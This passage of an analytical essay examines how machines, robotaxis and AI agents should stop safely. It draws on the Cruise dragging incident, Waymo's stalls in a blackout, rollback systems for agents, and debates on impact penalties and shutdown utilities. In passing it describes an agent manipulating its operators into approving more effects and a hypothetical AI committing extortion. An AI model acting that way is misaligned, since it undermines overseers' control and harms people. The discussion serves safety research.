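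The *Control Design* trade magazine article *How machines stop in emergency situations* shows how the choice of stop depends on circumstances. If a machine is holding a sheet of material under tension, cutting the power could break the sheet and damage the equipment, so a controlled stop is better. In a fire, the article recommends cutting the power immediately (category 0), because getting people out matters more than saving the sheet.

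In the building-site example, a category 0 stop corresponds to plan H. A category 2 stop resembles the agent that holds the beam in the air forever, and the standard rules it out for emergencies with a fixed rule, not a calculation. Unlike plan D, none of the categories has the machine undo its earlier work.

Category 1 resembles plan L, but it regulates motors, not loads. A hoist could meet it by slowing to a standstill under power and then cutting the power with the beam still in the air. To get plan L, the crane's designer has to define "stopped" as "load on the ground". The designer could also fit a brake that grips the hoist whenever the power fails, so that a Category 0 stop would leave the beam hanging safely, at least for a while. The same category can therefore be harmless on one crane and dangerous on another, depending on what holds the load when the power goes. The designer works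 this out before anyone uses the machine, so the operator only has to press the button.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car is harder to stop safely, because a good place to stop on one road may be a terrible one on another. When a car can't go on, it should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE defines terms for automated driving. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk needn't be minimal in any objective sense, and safety is explicitly outside J3016's scope.

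The manufacturer therefore has to fill in the details. The robotaxi company Cruise ranked its cars' malfunctions by how well the car could still drive, and gave each rank its own response. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission contains the list:

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
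| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns for repair |
| DS3 | A fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers out of places such as junctions |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The less the car can be trusted to drive, the less it does before it stops. This is a sensible way to limit a wind-down, and an AI agent could do the same if its operators knew how far to trust it. But Cruise's scale measures faults that the car can detect in itself, so it doesn't help if every component works but the car has misunderstood its surroundings.

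### A car that moved after the collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis is part of the same filing, reconstructed what happened in the seconds after that impact:

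- 0.23 seconds: the car's left front wheel ran over her.
- 1.78 seconds: the car came to a standstill with her underneath.
- 1.83 seconds: it began to pull over, dragging her along.
- 5.8 seconds: a mismatch between its wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, which triggered a stop.
- 8.8 seconds: it came to rest, about 20 feet further on. Its top speed during the manoeuvre was 7.7 miles per hour.

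After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop and keep the car there or pull over into the outermost lane. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the response depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the sensors used to locate objects for this decision detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a collision with the side of the car, which it treated as less severe, and chose to pull over.

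Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software kept searching for an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the incident. The car followed the stopping procedure its designers had intended for a minor side collision, in a situation where any movement was dangerous.

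The car finally stopped because of a much cruder rule, which responded to a difference in wheel speeds. The pedestrian's body was holding back one of the wheels. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. Its software never identified the person underneath, although her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If the car had waited just over three seconds when it first stopped, they could have seen the scene before it moved again, though they would have needed more time to understand it. Koopman suggests that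 earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old software would lead to a collision that risked serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary driving would rarely have exposed the flaw.

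### Stopped cars in a power cut

A rule of "stop and don't move" would have kept the pedestrian from being dragged, but cars that stopped and waited also caused harm in the same city two years later.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that the car may go, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 pm the remote workers fell behind with the requests, and some cars stood at junctions until somebody replied.

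Waymo (2026) reported to the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the Commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates how often dark signals stopped the cars.

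The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describe the consequences. A stopped robotaxi blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others obstructed fire crews at two fires, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but it traced the ambulance delay and the obstruction of crews at both fires to particular vehicles.

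Each robotaxi had a defensible reason to wait at a junction where the traffic lights were out, since a single stopped car is a nuisance but driving in at the wrong moment could kill someone. The trouble came from many cars waiting at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a commentary noting that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could mean moving another first. An impact penalty that each car calculated for itself might also miss this problem, because one more stopped car adds little to a jam already included in its baseline.

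The cars were also following a policy of asking a person and doing nothing until the person answered, which seems very safe in theory. But the power cut darkened many junctions at once, so the cars needed answers just when the staff were busiest. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park. This was an improvement, although the same kind of manoeuvre had dragged the pedestrian in 2023. It took a while to help, since the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm.

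Waymo has since given the system more information about the city. It added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark part of the city as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often.

### A safe state in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A halt alone is therefore not enough, but the article doesn't define a safe state.

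The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. The part of the Act that contains Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' page *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

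Technical standards may eventually fill the gap. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes the postponement as giving the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Existing standards offer little to copy. IEC 60204-1 describes ways of removing power and leaves the choice to a risk assessment, while J3016 describes a stable stop, which may not be safe. A general AI standard would have to cover both hiring software and medical devices, so it will probably also leave each provider to choose the safe state.

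### Undoing what a software agent has done

Software has an advantage over cranes and cars because it can often restore an earlier state exactly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the system's state, and a rollback returns the system to it. When a rollback is impossible, a compensating action, such as refunding a mistaken charge, may reduce the damage.

Database engineers have long used these tools to make a series of changes all-or-nothing, and researchers have recently applied them to AI agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's work on a task as a transaction. The transaction commits, meaning its results become final, only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. Otherwise the system rolls back its intermediate effects or compensates for them.

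Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a working system that delays anything it can't take back. Suppose an agent in the site office has to move a concrete delivery to another day:

1. The agent edits the site calendar and deletes the old delivery note. Cordon makes these changes in a separate copy of the files.
2. The agent writes to the supplier. Cordon holds the message in an outbox.
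3. Cordon checks the whole sequence against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy.
4. If the sequence passes, Cordon makes the changes to the real files and sends the message. If not, it discards both.

If a stop request arrives before the last step, the operators can simply delete the copy and empty the outbox. Nobody outside will know that the agent had started.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows in which an agent would break the rules. Without protection, the forbidden effect occurred in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test of five sequences of actions, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and Cordon passed all 15 checks on whether work could resume afterwards. These are good results for changes inside the computer, and the researchers limit their claim to those changes. Once Cordon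 has sent a message, it no longer treats that message as recoverable.

Holding messages back also has a limit, since a supplier can't answer an email that hasn't been sent. An agent whose task depends on replies has to commit in stages, and the stop request may come between two of them. If the agent has cancelled Monday's concrete delivery but hasn't yet ordered Tuesday's, halting leaves the site without concrete.

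Compensating actions are meant for such cases, and Kang and colleagues describe two systems that use them. SagaLLM (2025) works out a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) saves a checkpoint for each limited group of actions, and a separate "undo agent" keeps a list of what to reverse. STRATUS uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or undo a group, so someone first has to define what counts as severe.

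For the concrete, the compensating action would be to reorder Monday's delivery, which works only if the supplier still has a lorry free. Payments and messages have similar problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep running and remembering over long periods, observes that such effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any rollback mechanism.

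Rollback can cause a new error. *Revisable by Design* notes that an agent's context, meaning the text and beliefs it is working from, can always be rolled back, but the outside world can be rolled back only partly. If the operators restore an agent to a checkpoint from before it paid an invoice, the payment still stands but the agent has no memory of it, so it may pay again when it resumes. *Always-On Agents* lists duplicated actions like this as a known failure after a restart. The operators therefore need a record of payments and messages that survives the rollback.

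Deciding which actions are reversible also takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-step scale. They placed 203 above the lowest step, including 115 on the highest, which covers anything that discloses information to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were higher. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it, neither of which is visible in the tool's code.

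Their experiments also found that undoing an action in ordinary software can have unexpected results. In Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit failed to restore everything when the commit had completed a merge of two versions. In a database, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it later. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing the two would not have revealed the lost row.

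One response is to require a person's approval before every action that may be hard to reverse. When Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks, it would have produced about 1.6 approval requests per run. One person could handle the requests from a few agents, but with hundreds running at once, they could pile up as they did at Waymo.

### Who chose the safe state

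| System | Who chose | What they had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Factory machine | Its designer, after a risk assessment | What moves, falls or breaks when the power goes, and whether people are in danger |
| Cruise's car | The company's engineers, who wrote the responses the software chose from | Where a person might be after a collision, and when a blocked lane is better than further movement |
| Waymo's cars | The company, with remote workers deciding doubtful cases | How many cars might ask at once, and who else needs the road |
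| High-risk AI under Article 14 | Probably each provider, within any future standards | What an interruption does to the people who depend on the system |
| Software agent | Its developers, and whoever approves its actions | Who has seen or built on a change, and what leftover effects the user will accept |

Much of this knowledge is factual. A capable agent could find out for itself whether a hoist has a brake or a supplier has a free lorry, perhaps better than its designers could. Better perception would have prevented the dragging in 2023 without any change in the goals of Cruise's engineers.

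People had to decide how long an ambulance may wait while a car makes sure a junction is safe, and when a torn sheet stops mattering, because the facts alone don't determine those priorities. None of the systems here chooses its stop by measuring how much the world would change. A general measure may still be possible, since these engineers were building particular products and didn't need one. But these examples are relevant to whether anyone can pick acceptable side effects without knowing what people value.

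The people who bore the consequences of a stop often had no part in deciding how it would work. Waymo decided how its cars would wait, and the ambulance crew learned of that decision when a car was in their way. SFMTA has asked the state's regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans, consult the affected public agencies about them and rehearse them with those agencies. Waymo argues in its filing that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address in its new rules.

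## Does choosing acceptable side effects require knowledge of human values?

The engineers behind presses and robotaxis chose each safe stop with a particular product and its surroundings in mind. An impact penalty was supposed to spare AI designers that work. The main objection is that whoever sets up the penalty still makes the same choices, only less visibly. Spelled out, the argument has seven steps:

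1. An agent that receives a stop request often has several ways to stop, each with some side effect.
2. A shutdown utility U_S is safe only if it makes the agent choose a way with acceptable side effects.
3. An impact penalty can rank the options only after a designer has fixed its details, such as the baseline and the variables it covers.
4. Different details give different rankings, and physical facts don't determine which ranking is acceptable. That depends on what people care about.
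5. So a penalty that reliably leads to an acceptable stop contains knowledge of human values.
6. Operators most need an off switch when their attempt to write down human values has failed.
7. So an impact penalty can't define a safe stop without the knowledge that shutdown was meant to do without.

The inference from steps 5 and 6 to step 7 is the weakest part of the argument, because "knowledge of human values" could mean a complete account of what people want or just the knowledge that a pedestrian matters more than a fence. Designers who wrote a faulty U_N had no complete account, but they probably knew that a pedestrian matters more than a fence.

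### Six choices

Step 3 covers at least six separate choices, starting with which variables count. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot whose quickest route runs through a shallow pool, past a bucket of water that it will kick into the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, anyone can undo this by refilling the bucket from the pool. If they had balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath that somebody's late husband took, nobody can undo it. The robot does the same thing in all three cases. It also can't just avoid every bucket, because nearly every action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, and an agent that avoided all such harm would never act.

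Even an impact measure restricted to large objects can miss what matters to people. *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* (Armstrong, 2021) describes an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth, shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. Naiff and Goel conclude that a designer has to specify what is relevant to people before measuring impact.

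The baseline is also a choice. In the building site example, it determined whether the agent dropped the beam, lowered it or took down the building.

The designer must also choose the weights, or the auxiliary rewards that take their place. Lindner and colleagues point out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both need someone to specify which tasks might matter later. They argue more generally that current deviation measures need some notion of the value of an impact to work well. Giving everything equal weight doesn't avoid the choice, because the result then depends on how finely the designer divides up the world.

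A fourth choice is whether to count improvements as impact. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A penalty on all changes would discourage it anyway. When Turner discussed his 2018 proposal with readers, he called saving people from natural disasters a high-impact job, unsuitable for a low-impact agent. One critic replied that a penalty loose enough to let the agent merely warn people of a disaster would also let it cause one. Penalizing only losses requires a definition of loss, and "fewer reachable states" is an imperfect one. If the agent leaves a store of explosives unlocked, more states of the site become reachable, so this measure assigns no penalty.

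The penalty's strength, λ, determines how much impact the agent must prevent to justify delaying shutdown. With γ at 0.99, each extra step before switching off reduces the reward by about 0.01. If the measure counts displaced objects and λ is 0.002, one more step is worthwhile only if it prevents about five objects from being displaced. With λ at 0.01, preventing one displacement is enough. Naiff and Goel warn that a designer who chooses λ by watching how the agent behaves might settle on a value that only looks safe, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't.

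Finally, someone has to decide how long the AI may take to wind down. A limit of three steps rules out any rescue that takes four steps, however much people value what the rescue would save.

### The nuclear plant

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that paints every car pink. People will notice, as they should, but a penalty on all changes gives the AI a reason to interfere with their eyesight so that they don't. Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would exempt too much, because if the paint contains self-replicating machines, their spread also follows from completing the task. Yudkowsky calls the boundary between acceptable changes, such as the owners' surprise, and bad ones, such as the spread of the machines, value-laden. If the agent has to locate that boundary, he argues, its designers have given up the simplicity that made "low impact" more attractive than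 "low badness".

He then looks for a rule that doesn't require knowledge of human values. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to people seeing a pink car, and only a few lead to replicating machines, so the rule might permit the consequences that most ways of doing a task have in common.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is an AI with the task of shutting down a nuclear power plant. People would want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some. If 60 out of 100 possible procedures leak a little, the rule permits a leak, and a designer who forbids it anyway is using the knowledge that radioactivity harms people. By contrast, an AI that cures cancer will reduce hospitals' incomes, a large change that few people would want it to prevent. Yudkowsky thinks it would be difficult to sort such cases correctly with a generic measure, though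 he doesn't rule it out.

The example is even closer to the shutdown problem if the AI runs the plant's cooling pumps and its operators tell the AI itself to stop. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. If most ways of stopping the AI interrupt the cooling, overheated fuel is a typical consequence of stopping.

### An archive and a scrap heap

In a hypothetical case, two identical cellars on the building site are about to flood. One holds the only copy of a town's archive, and the other holds scrap cardboard. The mains power has failed, and the battery has only enough charge to run one pump until the water goes down. The agent then receives a stop request. It can start either pump in one step and then switch itself off, leaving the pump running, or it can halt at once and let both cellars flood. Nobody can restore the archive or the cardboard once it gets wet.

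There are four possible states: both dry, only the archive dry, only the heap dry, and both flooded. Both are dry at the start, and all four states are reachable from there. The plans' scores below use relative reachability with no discounting inside the measure, and the baseline is the state at the time of the request.

| Plan | Share of states lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75λ |
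| Save the archive | 0.5 | 0.99 − 0.5λ |
| Save the scrap heap | 0.5 | 0.99 − 0.5λ |

The penalty helps here, since the agent saves something whenever λ is above 0.04. But the agent has no reason to save the archive rather than the cardboard.

No change of formula will help as long as the measure is neutral between the two cellars. Let σ be the operation that swaps them in every description of the site. Because the cellars and pumps are alike, the swap doesn't affect which states lead to which others, or how quickly. A neutral measure is one that gives the same value after the swap:

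d(s, b) = d(σ(s), σ(b))

In the baseline b, both cellars are dry or both are flooded, so σ(b) = b. Swapping the cellars also turns "only the archive dry" into "only the heap dry". It follows that

d(only the archive dry, b) = d(only the heap dry, b)

and the plans tie for every λ. A small practical difference is then enough to make the agent choose badly. If the archive's pump is one step further away, saving the archive scores 0.980 − 0.5λ and saving the cardboard still scores 0.99 − 0.5λ, so the agent never saves the archive.

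A designer can break the tie without thinking about values, but the result is arbitrary. If the description lists the archive as three boxes and the cardboard as one heap, losing the archive makes 14 of 16 states unreachable and losing the cardboard makes 8 unreachable, so the agent saves the archive. If it lists the cardboard as three bales and the archive as one object, the agent saves the cardboard. Random auxiliary rewards, drawn independently for each state from the same distribution, are as likely to favour one as the other. Naiff and Goel suggest counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to anybody. But if an archivist cares only about the archive and a recycler cares equally about the cardboard, both losses get the same penalty again.

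The proof shows that no neutral measure chooses correctly in every case of this form. So if flooding the archive to save cardboard is unacceptable, a neutral measure can't guarantee an acceptable shutdown. The proof doesn't show that the designer needs a full theory of human values, because knowing that the archive matters more than the cardboard is enough to choose correctly in this case. It also doesn't show how often real choices are this symmetrical.

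They probably rarely are. People insure archives, control the humidity and consult the documents, so an agent with a good model of the town would find that more plans depend on the archive than on the cardboard. A reader of Armstrong's post made a similar argument about the bucket. An expensive salt mixture is useful for more goals than a cheap one, so attainable utility preservation should protect it more strongly without any information about preferences. This works for the industrial water, but not for the widow's bathwater, which has no other use. Similarly, the archive might hold one family's letters, which nobody else will ever need. The agent could still guess their importance from the lock on the door or the family's visits, but it would then be learning what people value from how they behave.

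### The hope of a simple core

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, gives a reason to think that designers may need to know much less about human values. A fairly simple quantity, roughly the impact on everything worth modelling on a large scale, might set an upper limit on the impact on things people care about. If so, keeping the total impact small would also keep the impact on those things small, and nobody would have to list them. He adds that it is easy to imagine aliens with very different minds working on this problem and finding a measure that people would also consider safe. If they could, recognizing big effects would not depend on specifically human values.

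Naiff and Goel add that people agree more about how big an event is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Overestimating impact can also be fairly harmless, because it makes an agent less useful but not more dangerous. Even a measure of things nobody cares about may be informative. People would count the moon's disappearance as a large impact because of its effects on everything else, even if they didn't care about the moon itself.

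This argument works well when the agent has a way of stopping that changes very little. If it can finish saving a file and switch off, a low total change is enough to show that the stop is safe, whoever owns the file. The two cellars are different because the total change is large, at 0.5, whichever one the agent rescues. The change in what people care about might be 0.5 if the archive floods and close to zero if the cardboard does. Both figures are within the upper limit, so the limit gives the agent no reason to prefer either rescue. The aliens would presumably notice both floods too, but there is no reason to expect them to rescue the archive.

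Scale is another problem. If T includes the orbits of the planets, almost any action will exceed a limit strict enough to protect people, and raising the limit to allow for changes in the orbits may also allow killing everyone. A simple core would have to exclude the orbits without anyone specifying that people don't care about them. Nobody has found one that does this reliably, and whether one exists is still an open question.

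### Keeping many goals within reach

Turner and Krakovna put more weight on what people can still do afterwards. In Turner's version, catastrophes, unlike benign events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. The impact measure succeeds if people can recover from whatever the agent has done. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". She said an agent with a general rule such as low impact might not do exactly what people wish, but it could at least avoid turning everything into paperclips.

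*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models the idea as a game between a person and an assistant. The person has a true reward function, R_θ, drawn from a distribution D(θ). The assistant starts work without knowing this function, and after a delay the person communicates all of it in a single turn. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the best policies balance the reward the assistant expects now against its expected ability to pursue the true objective later. The reward functions that solve the game look somewhat like attainable utility preservation.

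In that game the assistant itself carries on after the delay. At a shutdown, people take over, but the same reasoning suggests leaving them the state s with the highest value of

Σ over θ of D(θ) · V_θ(s)

where V_θ(s) is how well people could achieve objective θ starting from s. Suppose they will turn out to want either the archive or the cardboard, and whichever they want is worth 1 if it is dry. With probabilities of 0.5 each, the agent is back to a tie. With 0.6 for the archive and 0.4 for the cardboard, it saves the archive. So the agent doesn't need to know which objective is right, only roughly how likely each one is. That is far less than a complete account of human values, but the probabilities have to come from somewhere.

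In the comments on Armstrong's 2019 post *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, he and Turner disagreed about how much information about human values an impact penalty must contain. Armstrong argued that for anything an AI does, some utility function rates that act as the worst possible. He concluded that no useful behaviour is low-impact for every conceivable goal, so the designer has to leave some goals out. Turner replied that the same argument would show that friendly AI is impossible. He said that behaviour can be friendly to us without being friendly by every conceivable standard, and that it can likewise have a low impact on the vast majority of reasonable goals. Armstrong answered that defining "reasonable" requires some of our values. Turner thought that a very broad set of goals would do, including ones as odd as staying switched on or seeing as many blue pixels as possible,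 because most goals depend on the same resources and opportunities.

Turner is right that a contrived utility function proves little, and his broad set of goals may well detect an agent taking control of resources. But neither the archive nor the cardboard is much of a resource. An agent that wants to see blue pixels gains nothing from keeping either one dry, so adding more goals like this to the set doesn't help protect the archive.

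### If a stop need only avoid catastrophe

Losing a town's archive is sad but not catastrophic, so if a safe stop only has to avoid catastrophe, the agent that saves the cardboard has stopped safely. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that AI motivations in general need not be especially human-like, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. He concedes that this doesn't answer every standard worry, for example that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other principles allow.

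The lower standard makes the symmetry argument harder to use. Suppose one of the pumps protects spent reactor fuel instead of an archive. If contamination would close the site, make the crew ill and ruin the plans of everyone nearby, a measure of people's abilities gives that flood a much larger penalty than wet cardboard, and nobody has to tell the agent that radiation is bad. The measure would also barely penalize a shift in the planets' orbits over a billion years, since it takes almost nothing away from what people can do now. Greater harms usually interfere more with people's other plans, so a trivial side effect is less likely to receive the same penalty.

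One exception, raised by a reader of Turner's posts, is an AI that deliberately causes extreme suffering as part of an extortion scheme, which might involve very little physical change. Turner expected that the agent's aversion to being switched off would discourage this. He regarded suffering inside the agent's own computations as a separate problem that his measure didn't address.

Ordinary accidents are a more immediate difficulty. If a falling beam kills one worker, nearly everybody else can still do what they could do before, so the accident is far short of a catastrophe in Turner's sense. Still, no contractor would call it a safe stop. Avoiding catastrophe is a sensible standard for an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity, but a crane operator has to meet a higher one. Most of the difficult choices on a building site involve harms too small to be catastrophes but serious enough to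 make a stop unsafe.

### Shah's three requirements

In 2018, while discussing *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah turned the objection into a general challenge. He argued that no impact measure is likely to have all of these properties together:

- Objectivity: it doesn't depend on human values.
- Safety: it rules out every catastrophic plan.
- Usefulness: it still lets the AI do useful things.

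Shah illustrated this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. An objective measure gives AlphaGo the same penalty whether or not people care about that, so the measure either permits AlphaGo in a world where the program is a catastrophe or forbids it in a world where it is harmless. The same problem arises for any useful action that people might have hated.

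He included usefulness because the other two are easy to achieve without it. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 from its task and gets 0 for doing nothing. A flat penalty of 1.01 on everything except inaction is objective and keeps the agent from ever acting. This penalty met nearly all the requirements Turner had proposed for a good impact measure.

Shah offered the argument as a test that every new proposal should be able to pass, not as a proof. Turner responded that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. He also distrusted claims about all possible impact measures, because earlier problems that had looked insoluble had been solved, and it is easy to mistake failing to see a solution for proof that none exists. On the Go example, he said that a low-impact agent could win a game and still leave people able to beat it later, for instance by switching it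 off, and that human goals aren't the kind that one defeat ruins forever.

That is probably true of human goals, but it is also knowledge about them. If people did have goals of that kind, Turner's measure would permit a catastrophe, which was Shah's point. The reply therefore supports using the measure for beings like us, but weakens the claim that it is objective.

Another reader questioned Turner's demand for an example of a terrible outcome with low impact. They suggested that AI might speed up change until people no longer understood or controlled where the world was going, and said it wasn't clear that this would have a greater objective impact than AI doing what people wanted. They thought low impact would be the right aim if people had already decided not to transform the world and mainly feared doing it by accident.

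Krakovna largely agrees with Shah. She told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, but she doesn't think this matters much. A designer can put some human preferences into the measure, and keeping them in a separate low-impact term might make the reward easier to inspect. She was unsure whether this would be any easier than learning human values in general. In the comments on the bucket post, Armstrong agreed with her that impact measures need some human preferences but not all of them.

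By 2021 the argument was mostly about how much knowledge of human values is needed. When Armstrong wrote that "dangerous" and "large" depend on human values, Shah agreed but called it a very weak conclusion, because any very capable AI will contain information about human values, and GPT-3 already contained a great deal. Shah argued that an AI could behave like a well-motivated personal assistant without knowing everything that people value. Armstrong replied to another commenter that even making a cup of tea safely involves so many trade-offs that an AI able to judge them would be almost fully aligned. Shah's position seems more plausible for shutdown, which usually involves a handful of trade-offs. But an agent doesn't act on everything it knows, so U_S would still have to make the agent use this knowledge.

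### When there is no task left

Shutdown makes Shah's usefulness requirement much easier to meet, because after a stop request the agent only has to switch off. His flat penalty of 1.01 is useless for an AI doing a task, but it works well as a shutdown utility for a chatbot with nothing in progress. The chatbot scores 1 for halting at once and less than zero for doing anything else first. The penalty is objective, the chatbot stops, and stopping is safe as long as nothing depends on the chatbot. Yudkowsky's problem with acceptable consequences also shrinks, because there is no new task whose results people are supposed to notice and enjoy.

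On the building site, the same penalty gives H a score of 1 and L a score of 0.970 − 1.01 = −0.04, even if it applies only once, so the agent drops the beam. During ordinary work, a designer who can't decide what is acceptable can at least have the agent do nothing when in doubt. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggested such a rule in the discussion of Armstrong's 2021 post. In a trolley problem, where people die whether or not the AI acts, his AI would find neither option clearly acceptable, so it would do nothing and leave the decision to its supervisor. But with a beam in the air, doing nothing is one of the options in dispute, and the supervisor doesn't have time to step in.

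Shutdown also removes one way that human judgement could affect the penalty. Shah noted that attainable utility preservation depends indirectly on people's values, because the agent avoids actions that would make people switch it off. Once the agent is about to switch off anyway, it loses nothing if people disapprove, so it has no such reason to spare the archive, even if it knows that flooding the archive would make everyone furious.

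So the objection is weaker than usual for an AI that can halt harmlessly, and stronger for one whose operation is preventing damage. Much of the difference between these cases is factual, such as whether a brake holds the load or a pump keeps running after the AI stops. But when every available way of stopping destroys something, as in the example of the flooded cellars, the designer needs some knowledge of what people care about, and improving the agent's model of physics can't replace that knowledge.

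U_S may not need the same knowledge that failed in U_N. A stop request is evidence that something has gone wrong, perhaps in U_N, but it is weak evidence that the designers were wrong about everything. The greater danger is that both utilities share a mistake. Suppose U_N is wrong in one project out of ten and U_S in one out of a hundred. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in one project out of a thousand. If U_S is wrong only where U_N is also wrong, because the designers derived both from the same data, both are wrong in one out of a hundred. A short handwritten rule that puts people before property is less likely to repeat the mistakes in U_N, although it won't help the agent choose between the archive and the cardboard.

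## How could a small amount of value knowledge be supplied?

A neutral measure gives no basis for choosing between the archive and the cardboard, but anyone who has seen the two cellars could explain in a sentence which to choose. The designer has to get that information to the agent in time. The operators could supply it when they stop the agent, or earlier, as a written permission. The agent could also learn from people's past judgements, or infer what they care about from the condition of the site.

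### Showing operators the largest effects

An impact measure can be useful even if it can't tell good effects from bad ones. Yudkowsky suggests having the agent use it to sort a plan's expected effects by size, so that the operators can go down the list and decide which ones they accept. The list only has to include every large effect. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback.

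The list for plan D, measured from the state at the stop request, contains the beam and a hundred parts of the building. The list for plan H has the beam and ten scaffolding poles, and the list for plan L has only the beam. An operator could choose L in a few seconds. In the cellars, the two floods would tie for first place, which does no harm because a person reads both entries. The list could also include the steps for reversing each change, which Kang and colleagues' filter shows people before they approve an action.

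The agent has to keep the beam in the air while it waits for an answer, so it keeps acting after the operators have told it to stop. Some rules for agent software forbid this. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software that runs an agent's tools, requires that no tool start after the system accepts a stop and that every open request for approval be withdrawn. These rules are sensible for an agent that edits files, but on the site they would prevent the agent from asking about the beam and from lowering it.

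Asking the operators also gives the agent a new way to reduce its penalty. If effects they approve no longer count, the agent can persuade them to approve more. Yudkowsky notes that the designer would somehow have to remove the agent's preference for doing this.

### Choosing one question

Operators who have just pressed a stop button may have time for only one question. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, worked out how an agent should choose it. They describe the world as a set of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The agent knows that it may change some features (free) and must not change others (locked). It treats the rest (unknown) as locked until somebody tells it otherwise. The method has four steps:

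1. The agent plans as if every unknown feature were free, and notes which ones its best plan would change.
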